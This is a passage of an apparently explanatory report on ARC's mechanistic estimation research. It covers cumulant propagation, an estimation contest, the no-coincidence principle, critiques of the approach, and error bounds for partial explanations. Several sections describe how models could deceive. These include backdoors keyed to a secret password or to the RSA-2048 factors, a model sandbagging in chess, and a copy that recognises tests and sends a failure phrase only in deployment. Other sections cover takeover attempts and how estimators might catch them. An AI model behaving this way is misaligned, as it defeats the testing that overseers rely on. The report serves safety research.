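or about 0.0001 if $n$ is 20. The estimator takes account of the 100 outputs it has computed and keeps the default of 0 for the other million or so inputs, because the explanation provides no link between them.

If the network returns 1 for every input, this estimate is badly wrong and the sample average is right. ARC replies that such a regularity must have a cause in the weights, and that a better explanation would include that cause. The conjecture is therefore mostly a claim that whenever sampling would reveal a pattern, the pattern has a short explanation.

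Some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation beyond the individual cases. In another of ARC's examples, a circuit takes 100 bits but only the first 10 affect its output, and by chance it returns 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible values. The explanation can include the fact that only 10 bits matter, but the estimator still has to work through the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it can count those exactly and assume that half of the rest return 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This is why the conjecture is only that the estimator can match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

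The explanation need not be readable to people. ARC expects it to be in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The estimator does not have to check the explanation either, so a wrong one could lead to a wrong estimate, whereas in a compact proof it can only lead to a weak bound. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, but it would then have to multiply the allowed computing time by the number of weights, which is clearly impractical for a network with a billion weights.

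A formal definition of "mechanistic" would make it easier to search for good estimators, especially with AI systems. ARC hoped to replace the word with a numerical test. The squared error of an estimate from $N$ random samples is proportional to $1/N$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum, which would make it slightly better than sampling. About six months into the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the proof checker Lean has verified. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 December, presents the counterexample along with the researchers' earlier results. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators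 to do as well as sampling. But Hilton and colleagues have largely given up on a simple formal substitute for it. They also note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often pass the numerical test without being mechanistic.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed method applies to networks with random weights, before any training. These networks have no learned structure, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation of what they have learned. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, and each step of training to a later, much harder case.

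The method, cumulant propagation, follows the cumulants of the activation distribution through the network, rather than a single input. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in any number of dimensions), so they measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian.

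Multiplying by weights is the easy step. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then after multiplication by a weight matrix $W$ they have

$$\mu' = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = W \Sigma W^{\top},$$

and similar exact rules hold for higher orders. The difficulty comes with the ReLU. Here the method uses a Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. For a standard Gaussian input $z$,

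$$\max(0,z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z^2-1) + \dots$$

If two inputs have correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their outputs follows term by term:

$$\text{Cov} = 0.25\rho + 0.080\rho^2 + 0.007\rho^4 + \dots$$

A very small network shows how the steps fit together. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, and it computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2), \quad y = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2).$$

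We want to find the average of $y$ without running the network. The inputs to the first two ReLUs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and the formula gives a covariance of 0.180. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ therefore has mean 0 and variance $0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.180 = 0.322$. If we treat this difference as Gaussian, the average of $y$ is $0.399 \times \sqrt{0.322} = 0.227$.

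The exact answer is 0.178. Assuming that $h_1$ and $h_2$ were independent would have given 0.329, so tracking the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. The remaining error arises because $h_1 - h_2$ is far from Gaussian. It is exactly 0 on the 35% of inputs where both ReLUs are off. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant brings the estimate to 0.206. (The third-order cumulant is zero here, by symmetry.) In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of activations instead of two, which usually brings its input much closer to a Gaussian, so the corrections are smaller and the method works better.

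ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* classifies this as a deduction–projection estimator, because it alternates between working out the next state and simplifying it. The simplification is needed to keep the calculation manageable, because at a width of 256 there are 256 means, about 65,000 covariances and 17 million third-order cumulants. ARC has built estimators of the same type for other random problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula. Most of them roughly match sampling, but the one for the permanent of a random matrix does not yet match it.

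### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), ARC researchers analysed the method's error, changed the algorithm as a result, and tested it. Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, typically by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for width $n$, so the later terms of the covariance formula quickly become negligible. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so every term matters. The algorithm therefore handles repeated neurons separately, for example by calculating Gaussian variances exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate handling and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

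They proved two theorems about a network of fixed depth with random Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs. To reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, random sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm matches this. A version that stores the higher cumulants more compactly takes time proportional to

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is faster by a factor of the width. The second result holds only if the required squared error is at most of order $1/n^2$, an accuracy for which sampling needs on the order of $n^2$ runs. Both are statements about averages over random networks as the width grows, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of the estimate for any particular network. They also assume that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes the ReLU, although the researchers expect to be able to remove this condition.

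In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the better versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four, with some gains above 100. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that barely affect the count.

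Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on rare events by replacing the last ReLU in four-layer networks with a check for whether the neuron's input exceeded 3. The network's average output was then the probability of exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million with a typical error under 30%. Such probabilities are 100 times too small to show up reliably in that many runs, and sampling would need about six million runs to be as accurate. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to around 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times too small for 5,695 runs to detect reliably.

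Developers could also use such estimates in training. The algorithm's output changes smoothly with the weights, so a training program can adjust the weights to lower an estimated failure probability even if no failure occurs during training. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of training on a harmless task, teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only while the weights are close to random.

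The method's main weakness is depth. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, the researchers conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error, relative to the output variance, of at most about $(L/n)^K$ up to a constant. With $K=3$, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight. The relative error of random sampling depends only on the number of samples, so sampling becomes more competitive as networks get deeper.

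### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to find better algorithms. Contestants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate each neuron's average activation for Gaussian inputs. According to AIcrowd, contestants could use any legitimate method, including sampling. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best algorithms would be mechanistic and would avoid sampling entirely.

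The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide and eight layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the first prize round would keep that width and increase the depth to 32 layers. Each network's computing budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. Programs were ranked from the lowest score up, and a program's score was its squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, counted as at least 10%.

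AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the top methods in the 32-layer round "tended to be based on variations of sampling". *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), by a high-scoring contestant, uses cubature, which runs the network on carefully chosen points instead of random ones. The 66,048 points are spread so evenly over a sphere that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five. The error therefore comes only from the part of the network's behaviour that such polynomials don't capture.

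The table compares this entry with plain sampling and with cumulant propagation, which the same contestant ran on networks of the contest's size. The plain sampling figure comes from a slightly different set of networks.

| Method | Squared error in final layer | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation, second order | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.8% |
| Cumulant propagation, third order | $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 304% |
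| Plain sampling | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 100% |
| Cubature | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 41% |

Third-order cumulant propagation would have needed three times the whole budget and still had an error 28 times that of cubature. Another contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), used a similar set of points in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

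jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the contestants' published write-ups with the help of a language model. The leading documented entries all relied on cubature or other refined sampling. A fully mechanistic entry by a group called Team Puffi borrowed a technique from cosmology to summarise the fourth-order cumulants cheaply. It reduced the error of third-order propagation by 77%, but its score was still about 19 times worse than skibidi toilet's. The organisers removed two implausibly good entries from the top of the public leaderboard. The entry that then took first place had a score about five times better than skibidi toilet's, and its author had not published the method.

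The leading programs used some facts about how the networks work. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles every activation, and skibidi toilet used this to reduce the problem to points on a sphere. The program also calculated some averages in the first two layers exactly. Team Puffi's best entry combined cubature with a mechanistic estimate at the ninth layer, and jamesrahenry reports that the estimate cut the entry's error by about 18%. But all of these programs run the network on tens of thousands of inputs and rely on the other inputs behaving similarly.

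So for now, the contest counts against ARC's prediction about the best algorithms for deep random networks. It provides less evidence about rare failures, because it measured average activations. A set of 66,048 points will usually miss an event that happens once in a billion inputs, however evenly the points are spread. ARC has shown an advantage on rare events only in four-layer networks, and nobody has run the same test at 32 layers in the contest.

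In one experiment in the census, most of a second-order method's error at each layer came from errors carried over from the layer before, which suggests where the mechanistic methods lose accuracy. A contestant gave the method the true means and covariances at every layer, so that errors could not build up. It would then have scored better than skibidi toilet's entry but worse than the first-place entry.

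For the second prize round, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep, explicitly to help methods like cumulant propagation. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's algorithm had beaten sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early entry that combined estimates from covariance propagation and sampling, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Submissions closed on 17 October. AIcrowd determines the final rankings by rerunning the programs on new networks, and it was still doing this for the 32-layer round when the second round opened. A separate prize goes to the entry that contributes most to understanding. For this prize, ARC favours mechanistic ideas over methods that rely heavily on sampling (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026).

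## Extending the estimates to trained networks

ARC's estimators can beat sampling on networks with random weights, in which any two neurons are almost unrelated. Training creates relationships between neurons, and an estimator that doesn't know about them can be badly wrong. Suppose a network fails when the sum of 256 activations exceeds 80, and each activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the activations are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{256} = 16$, and it exceeds 80 about 3 times in 10 million. If training has given every pair a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the sum becomes

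$$256 + 256 \times 255 \times 0.1 = 6{,}784.$$

The standard deviation is then about 82, and the network fails about 17% of the time.

Cumulant propagation tracks correlations between pairs of activations, so it could capture this pattern. But it has to leave out most relationships among larger groups of activations, and training can create important structure in those relationships. ARC therefore wants to give its estimators an explanation of what a network has learned.

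### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and announced that its plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation that would have let you predict it. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour takes not much more compute than training the network.

Christiano bases his argument for the first bet on the record of mathematics and physics. If simulated billiard balls spend more time on one side of the table than expected, researchers look for the cause until their calculations agree with the simulation, and they have eventually succeeded in essentially every such case. Machine learning is the exception, since anyone can count how many random maths problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can calculate that number from its weights. Christiano thinks machine learning differs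 from the other cases only in its complexity.

He considers the first bet very likely to be right, but gives the second less than even odds. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Training discovers much more complex phenomena by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, so perhaps gradient descent can find the explanations too. The history may be a biased sample, though, because mathematicians tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

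Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals at about 10%. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend them to models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling can't, all before superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

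The trained networks that ARC studies are still tiny. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. A model with a trillion weights is about 700 million times larger than the largest of these. Christiano acknowledged in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and said that explaining the collection would be a huge milestone.

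### The no-coincidence principle

The first bet has its roots in an essay by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). His no-coincidence principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. One of his examples is

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

A number picked at random would have about a one in a trillion chance of being as close to a whole number as $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is. Number theory explains this by showing that $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ equals the whole number $640320^3 + 744$ plus a series of extremely small terms.

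Mathematicians also use the principle in reverse. Nobody has proved that 7 makes up a tenth of the digits of π. But if the 7s eventually ran out, there would have to be a reason, and it would probably show in the 62.8 trillion digits already calculated. ARC applies the principle to trained networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network, so its weights should contain a reason.

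Some coincidences happen for no reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of a large power of 2, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime, although only about 7% of numbers of that size are. He restricts his principle to "natural" mathematical statements, but it is hard to say what would make a statement about a billion weights natural. Hilton proposes using the length of the statement instead. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. ARC looks for reasons only when there are many more coincidences than chance would produce.

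ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These circuits transform a string of $3n$ bits in such a way that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end this way, and if the circuit shuffled strings at random, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of an output that does too. The chance that none of them do is

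$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, you would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, which could describe the circuit's structure. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false.

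Because of this weaker requirement, the program can accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and shuffles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. That is high enough that the program should accept the circuit because of its untouched bits. But 63% of such circuits lack the property, so this kind of explanation makes a surprising fact plausible but not certain.

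If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If that assumption holds, critics could disprove the conjecture by disproving any of those versions.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plans, also doubts the informal principle. The counterexample that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture, according to which any square grid whose side is a multiple of 4 can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason for it and found none.

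### Recording structure during training

Even if every network has a short explanation, it may be impossible to find by looking at the finished weights. Winer takes the argument from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. Suppose one program is always safe, and another is safe unless its input contains a secret 100-bit password. Once both are scrambled, an inspector could tell them apart only by finding the password among $10^{30}$ possibilities. The short explanation of the second program is that it checks for this password, but the inspector has no practical way to discover that. Since a network's weights can encode such a program, no efficient method of inspecting finished weights can work on every network.

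This is a worst case. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles networks this way, and the many readable neurons in trained networks suggest that it mostly doesn't. But ARC wants methods that still work if a model is deceptive, so it does not want to rely on training leaving networks unscrambled.

Someone who watched the scrambling would know the original program. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. An estimator would use this record as advice when calculating the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability. For example, a model might learn that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If the record includes this fact, the estimator can count a plan to mass-produce those chemicals as a catastrophe, even if no human knows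 about the danger.

ARC does not yet know how to write such a record. Winer's best guess is that it should be some kind of compressed description. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a very short program describes them completely. But running that program means repeating all of the training, so an estimator would also need longer descriptions that take less time to run. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag".

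The plan also requires ARC's tools to be in use from the start of training. Matolcsi notes that a company might only be further training a model it built years earlier. He thinks ARC accepts that this could make its plans unworkable, unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch. The recording must also take little compute, and Christiano is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

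### Facts with no deeper explanation

ARC recommends Matolcsi's criticisms to readers who want to understand the objections to its research. He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the reason for that lies in American politics, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if an explanation can include brute facts, it might also include "the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to", which fits every test, and the explanation would then be no better than the tests.

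A search for explanations can also explain more than the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that gets credit for deeper explanations might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reaches the mechanism behind some rare deception. ARC called this problem capacity allocation, and Matolcsi knew of no solution to it.

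Mark Xu of ARC replied that training already solves a similar problem. A network learns, without being told to, to memorise Obama's name but to derive facts about falling fruit from a general rule, because this improves its predictions. A search for explanations with a suitable scoring rule might divide its effort in the same way. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find what helps the model perform, whereas the search has to find any scheming, even if the scheming contributes nothing to performance.

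Hilton at first defended a more limited goal, a formal theory of explanations good enough to apply to neural networks. He later agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid brute facts, because any model that poses a risk will have learned from real data. He still expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC could explain networks that do purely mathematical tasks.

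In comments from 2026, Christiano reports that ARC has changed its position. In 2025, it was prepared to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, although the queen's value follows from the rules of chess. It now aims to explain everything about a computation. For example, it wants to use a chess model's weights to predict how much losing the queen lowers the chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than playing out games would.

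Brute facts are then allowed only about data from the outside world, and ARC would look for the simplest ones that account for the model's behaviour. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because you have to specify the model to state it, so a set of simpler facts that led to the same behaviour would be preferable.

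Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to explain a computation. The search for an explanation no longer has to decide what matters, but it has to cover all the structure that training has put into the model. The estimator can deal with unstructured details by running for longer. Christiano accepts that this makes the plan look much more ambitious. It also makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can't blame brute facts if it fails to explain a chess network. He guesses that explaining the small network that evaluates positions for the chess program Stockfish would be about halfway to explaining a language model.

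Someone would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to include. Christiano wants roughly the facts the model could have learned, but ARC has not tested this. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to comment. In 2025, he estimated that the ambitious plan had about a 0% chance of working, while people at ARC usually said 10–20%.

### Triggers too rare to estimate

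Another of Matolcsi's objections would apply even if ARC had a perfect explanation. The system in Filan's example misbehaves only when it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048. In a test distribution of random numbers of the right length, these would appear less than once in $10^{300}$ inputs. An estimate of the failure probability could be exactly right for that distribution and still be useless, because the model will certainly fail once someone factors the number and gives it the factors. Developers couldn't train the behaviour away either, because such a small probability would be indistinguishable from noise. Hilton listed this among the objections that concern him most. According to Matolcsi, ARC expects to need more sophisticated methods for such cases, but had not proposed any.

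One partial answer, based on Christiano's 2026 comments on chess, is to make an estimate for each input as it arrives. If a chess model deliberately plays badly in certain positions, its estimated chance of winning would drop in those positions, although the estimator would not report that the model isn't trying. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt. For the RSA-2048 trigger, the warning would come only when an input contained the factors, so operators would have to run the estimator on every input and stop the model before it acted. Christiano adds that this method would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

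Matolcsi doubts that anyone could estimate even some less extreme probabilities, such as the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks there are too many unlikely routes to that ending for anyone to add up. ARC usually replied that its estimates only have to be as good as what the model itself "knows", but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant.

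### Sampling the world but not the model

Analysing a network's weights cannot reveal how many people will ask it for homework help and how many for relationship advice. Winer accepts that developers have to learn this from samples, but he lets them sample only the world, not the model. Gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way.

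In the simplest case, this can be much more efficient than testing. Suppose a network takes a single number as its input and fails when that number exceeds 4. Developers know the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, but don't know its mean. They draw 10,000 inputs and find an average of 0, which is accurate to about 0.01. The bell curve then gives a failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000, and the uncertainty about the mean changes this by only about 4%. Testing the network on 10,000 such inputs would produce no failures 73% of the time.

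The calculation assumes a bell curve. If one input in 10,000 came from another source and always exceeded 4, the true failure rate would be about four times the estimate, and a sample of 10,000 would contain no such input 37% of the time. Winer acknowledges that ARC probably needs some prior assumption about the distribution, and a bell curve is far simpler than the distribution of prompts people write.

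Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If these properties tend to occur together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives far too low an estimate, as with ARC's three conditions for a catastrophe. But here the correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so it might not show up in the weights. Under Winer's rule, developers could look for it in a much larger collection of prompts, without running the model on them.

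### Inputs that other models write

Winer makes an exception to his premise for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data. Inputs written by AI models are a broader problem. An AI agent may read its own earlier notes, as well as web pages, code and messages that other models wrote, and gradient descent has shaped all of this text.

Suppose two copies of a model work together, and one copy fails if the other sends it a certain phrase. Developers collect 10,000 messages during testing and never see the phrase. By the $3/n$ rule, they conclude that it appears in fewer than 3 messages in 10,000. But if the sender can recognise a test and uses the phrase only in deployment, its frequency in deployment could be anything. The developers treated the messages as part of the world, but a model produced them, so Winer's reason for not trusting samples of the receiver's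 behaviour applies equally to the sender's.

Inputs are suspect if the process that produced them could have adapted to the model or to the people testing it, whether that process is a human or a machine. Automatic readings from a weather station are safe to sample because nobody has optimised them for their effect on the model that reads them. Prompts from a human attacker are unsafe if the attacker keeps rewriting them until one works. A copy of the same model is a particularly worrying source, because whatever led one copy to misbehave may also be present in the other.

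Developers could analyse the sender and the receiver together as one large network, but they would need the sender's weights and training record, which may belong to another company. The sender has its own inputs, so the analysis would have to continue back to data that nobody had optimised. Researchers have also considered using a trained generator to define the input distribution, which would make the failure probability an exact mathematical quantity. But the generator learned from real data, so they would have to explain the generator too.

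The model might also build a new AI system and hand the work to it. Christiano accepts that an explanation of the first system gives no guarantee about the second, which someone would have to align separately.

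## When only part of the mechanism is known

Researchers can explain some of what a language model computes, but nobody has explained all of it for even one model. A safety constraint can still hold if there is a limit on how much the unexplained part can do.

### A margin for the residual

Suppose a network must keep some number $f(x)$ at or below a limit $c$ for every input $x$ in the domain $D$. The number might be the score that the network gives to a forbidden action. Split it into two parts,

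$$f(x) = g(x) + r(x),$$

where $g$ is what the mechanistic model predicts and $r$ is the residual, which the model leaves out. If the size of the residual never exceeds some number $\rho$, then

$$g(x) \le c - \rho \ \text{ for all } x \in D \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x) \le c \ \text{ for all } x \in D.$$

If the limit is 10 and $g$ never exceeds 7, the constraint holds as long as $\rho$ is at most 3. If $\rho$ is 2, $f$ never exceeds 9, so the margin shrinks from 3 to 1.

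This works even if nobody understands the residual. If $g$ is set to zero, the whole network is the residual, and finding $\rho$ is the ordinary verification problem. A good explanation helps because it leaves a residual that is smaller or easier to bound. In the largest-of-four proofs, much of the difficulty came from unstructured errors, which made the provable $\rho$ far larger than the true one.

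If researchers can't prove a bound on the residual, they can measure it. Suppose they run the network on 10,000 inputs and set $\rho$ to the largest residual they see. By the $3/n$ rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same distribution have a larger residual. But they could have got the same figure without a mechanistic explanation, by testing $f$ itself on 10,000 inputs and finding no failures. The constraint rests on observed behaviour again, and it is no longer valid if the input distribution changes.

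The explanation may still add some reassurance. If the largest residual in the sample is 0.2 and the margin is 3, a failure would require a residual 15 times as large as any observed. That is a good reason for confidence if residuals vary smoothly, but a hidden trigger could make one jump suddenly.

Researchers often report only an average error, which supports even less. The share of inputs on which the residual exceeds $\rho$ is at most

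$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\rho^2}.$$

If the root-mean-square residual is 0.1 and the margin is 3, at most about one input in 900 fails. Lowering that bound to one in a billion from the average alone would require a root-mean-square residual about 30,000 times smaller than the margin.

### Robust control

Engineers in robust control have dealt with the same problem since the late 1970s. They design a controller using a simplified model of a machine, then prove that the controller is safe for every disturbance within a known bound, whatever the cause.

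*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) studies a small two-wheeled robot that has to balance upright. One of the paper's controllers allows for a disturbance of up to 0.075 volts on a motor that takes at most 2.2 volts. It plans 20 steps ahead, or a fifth of a second, as if there were no disturbance. For each step, it uses a bound on how far the real robot could have drifted from the plan, and tightens the limits on speed, tilt and voltage by that amount. This is the condition $g \le c - \rho$, where $g$ is the plan and $\rho$ is the bound on the drift $r$.

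Feedback keeps the drift small. At every step, the controller corrects part of the existing error, and a new disturbance adds to what is left. If $\delta_i$ is the limit on the error after $i$ steps, then

$$\delta_{i+1} = 0.815\,\delta_i + \delta_1.$$

However long this continues, the limit never exceeds $\delta_1/(1-0.815)$, or about 5.4 times the first error. The engineers chose the factor of 0.815 themselves.

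The simplified model is also linear, whereas a real robot's motion is not. In another part of their analysis, Fici and colleagues write the motion as a linear part plus a remainder, which is small when the robot is nearly upright. This lets them prove that the robot recovers from any starting position in a certain region. They describe this region as highly conservative, so they also simulate many random starting positions to estimate the full region from which the robot can recover. The evidence for recovery outside the proved region is therefore statistical.

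Robust control can also handle a model learned from data. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) treats the model's entire error as a disturbance, with a bound that covers the operating range and grows with the size of the control input. Mechanistic models of networks would need a similar bound on their error. *Parallelized Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that most guarantees in predictive control depend on the accuracy of the underlying model.

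The method is harder to apply to a trained network for two reasons. A control engineer can often get $\rho$ from physics or a motor's specifications, but for a network it has to come from the weights. The engineer also adds feedback to shrink errors, while a network's layers may shrink or amplify them, depending on how training set the weights.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose an explanation of a 30-layer network gets each layer wrong by 1% of the size of the activations. Each layer also receives the errors from earlier layers. A transformer layer adds its output to the activations that enter it, so an existing error passes through unchanged, and it may also change the layer's output. If the output changes by at most half the size of the error, the layer can amplify the error by up to 1.5 times.

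In the worst case, every error points in the direction that later layers amplify most. The total after 30 layers is then

$$0.01 \times (1 + 1.5 + 1.5^2 + \dots + 1.5^{29}) = 0.01 \times \frac{1.5^{30}-1}{0.5} \approx 3{,}800,$$

or 3,800 times the size of the signal. Real activations would not go that far wrong, because transformers keep rescaling them. The number means that the bound excludes nothing.

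If the errors are independent and no layer amplifies them, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is $0.01 \times \sqrt{30}$, or about 5%. These two calculations differ in two assumptions, which the table treats separately. The last row uses the robot's factor.

| What each layer does to earlier errors | All errors add up | Errors are independent (typical total) |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifies them 1.5 times | 3,800 times the signal | 1,700 times the signal |
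| Leaves them the same size | 30% | 5% |
| Shrinks them to 0.815 of their size | 5% | 2% |

Amplification affects the bound far more than independence does. With amplification, the first layer's error alone makes up a third of the worst-case total, so the errors can't cancel much. A researcher who wants a useful bound should look first for evidence that layers don't amplify errors, at least in the directions where the explanation is wrong. The factor of 1.5 is a limit for the worst direction, and most errors will point in other directions.

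Measurements on real models look much better than the worst case. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, with reconstructions from ordinary sparse autoencoders. Each later autoencoder received activations that the earlier ones had already distorted. The model's loss rose by less than the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone. Perhaps the errors at different layers damaged much of the same information, so the sum counts that damage more than once.

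Poduval and colleagues also tried autoencoders that reconstruct only the part of each layer's activations that a linear formula can't predict from the previous replaced layer. These explained less of the variance in the activations than ordinary autoencoders did (78–86%, against 82–90%), but they preserved the model's predictions better when every autoencoder received undistorted activations. At best, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 with all four layers replaced. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how much a residual affects the output. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, so they don't rule out a rare input on which the errors reinforce one another.

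### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The residual includes whatever a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers usually report the share of variance the autoencoder explains, but Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this figure can be misleading. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance.

Many language models have a few enormous activations, which help attention to settle on tokens that carry little information. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these put about 99.9% of all the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder gets nearly full marks for reproducing that one direction. If $w$ is its share of the variance, then

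$$\text{total unexplained} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained in all other directions}.$$

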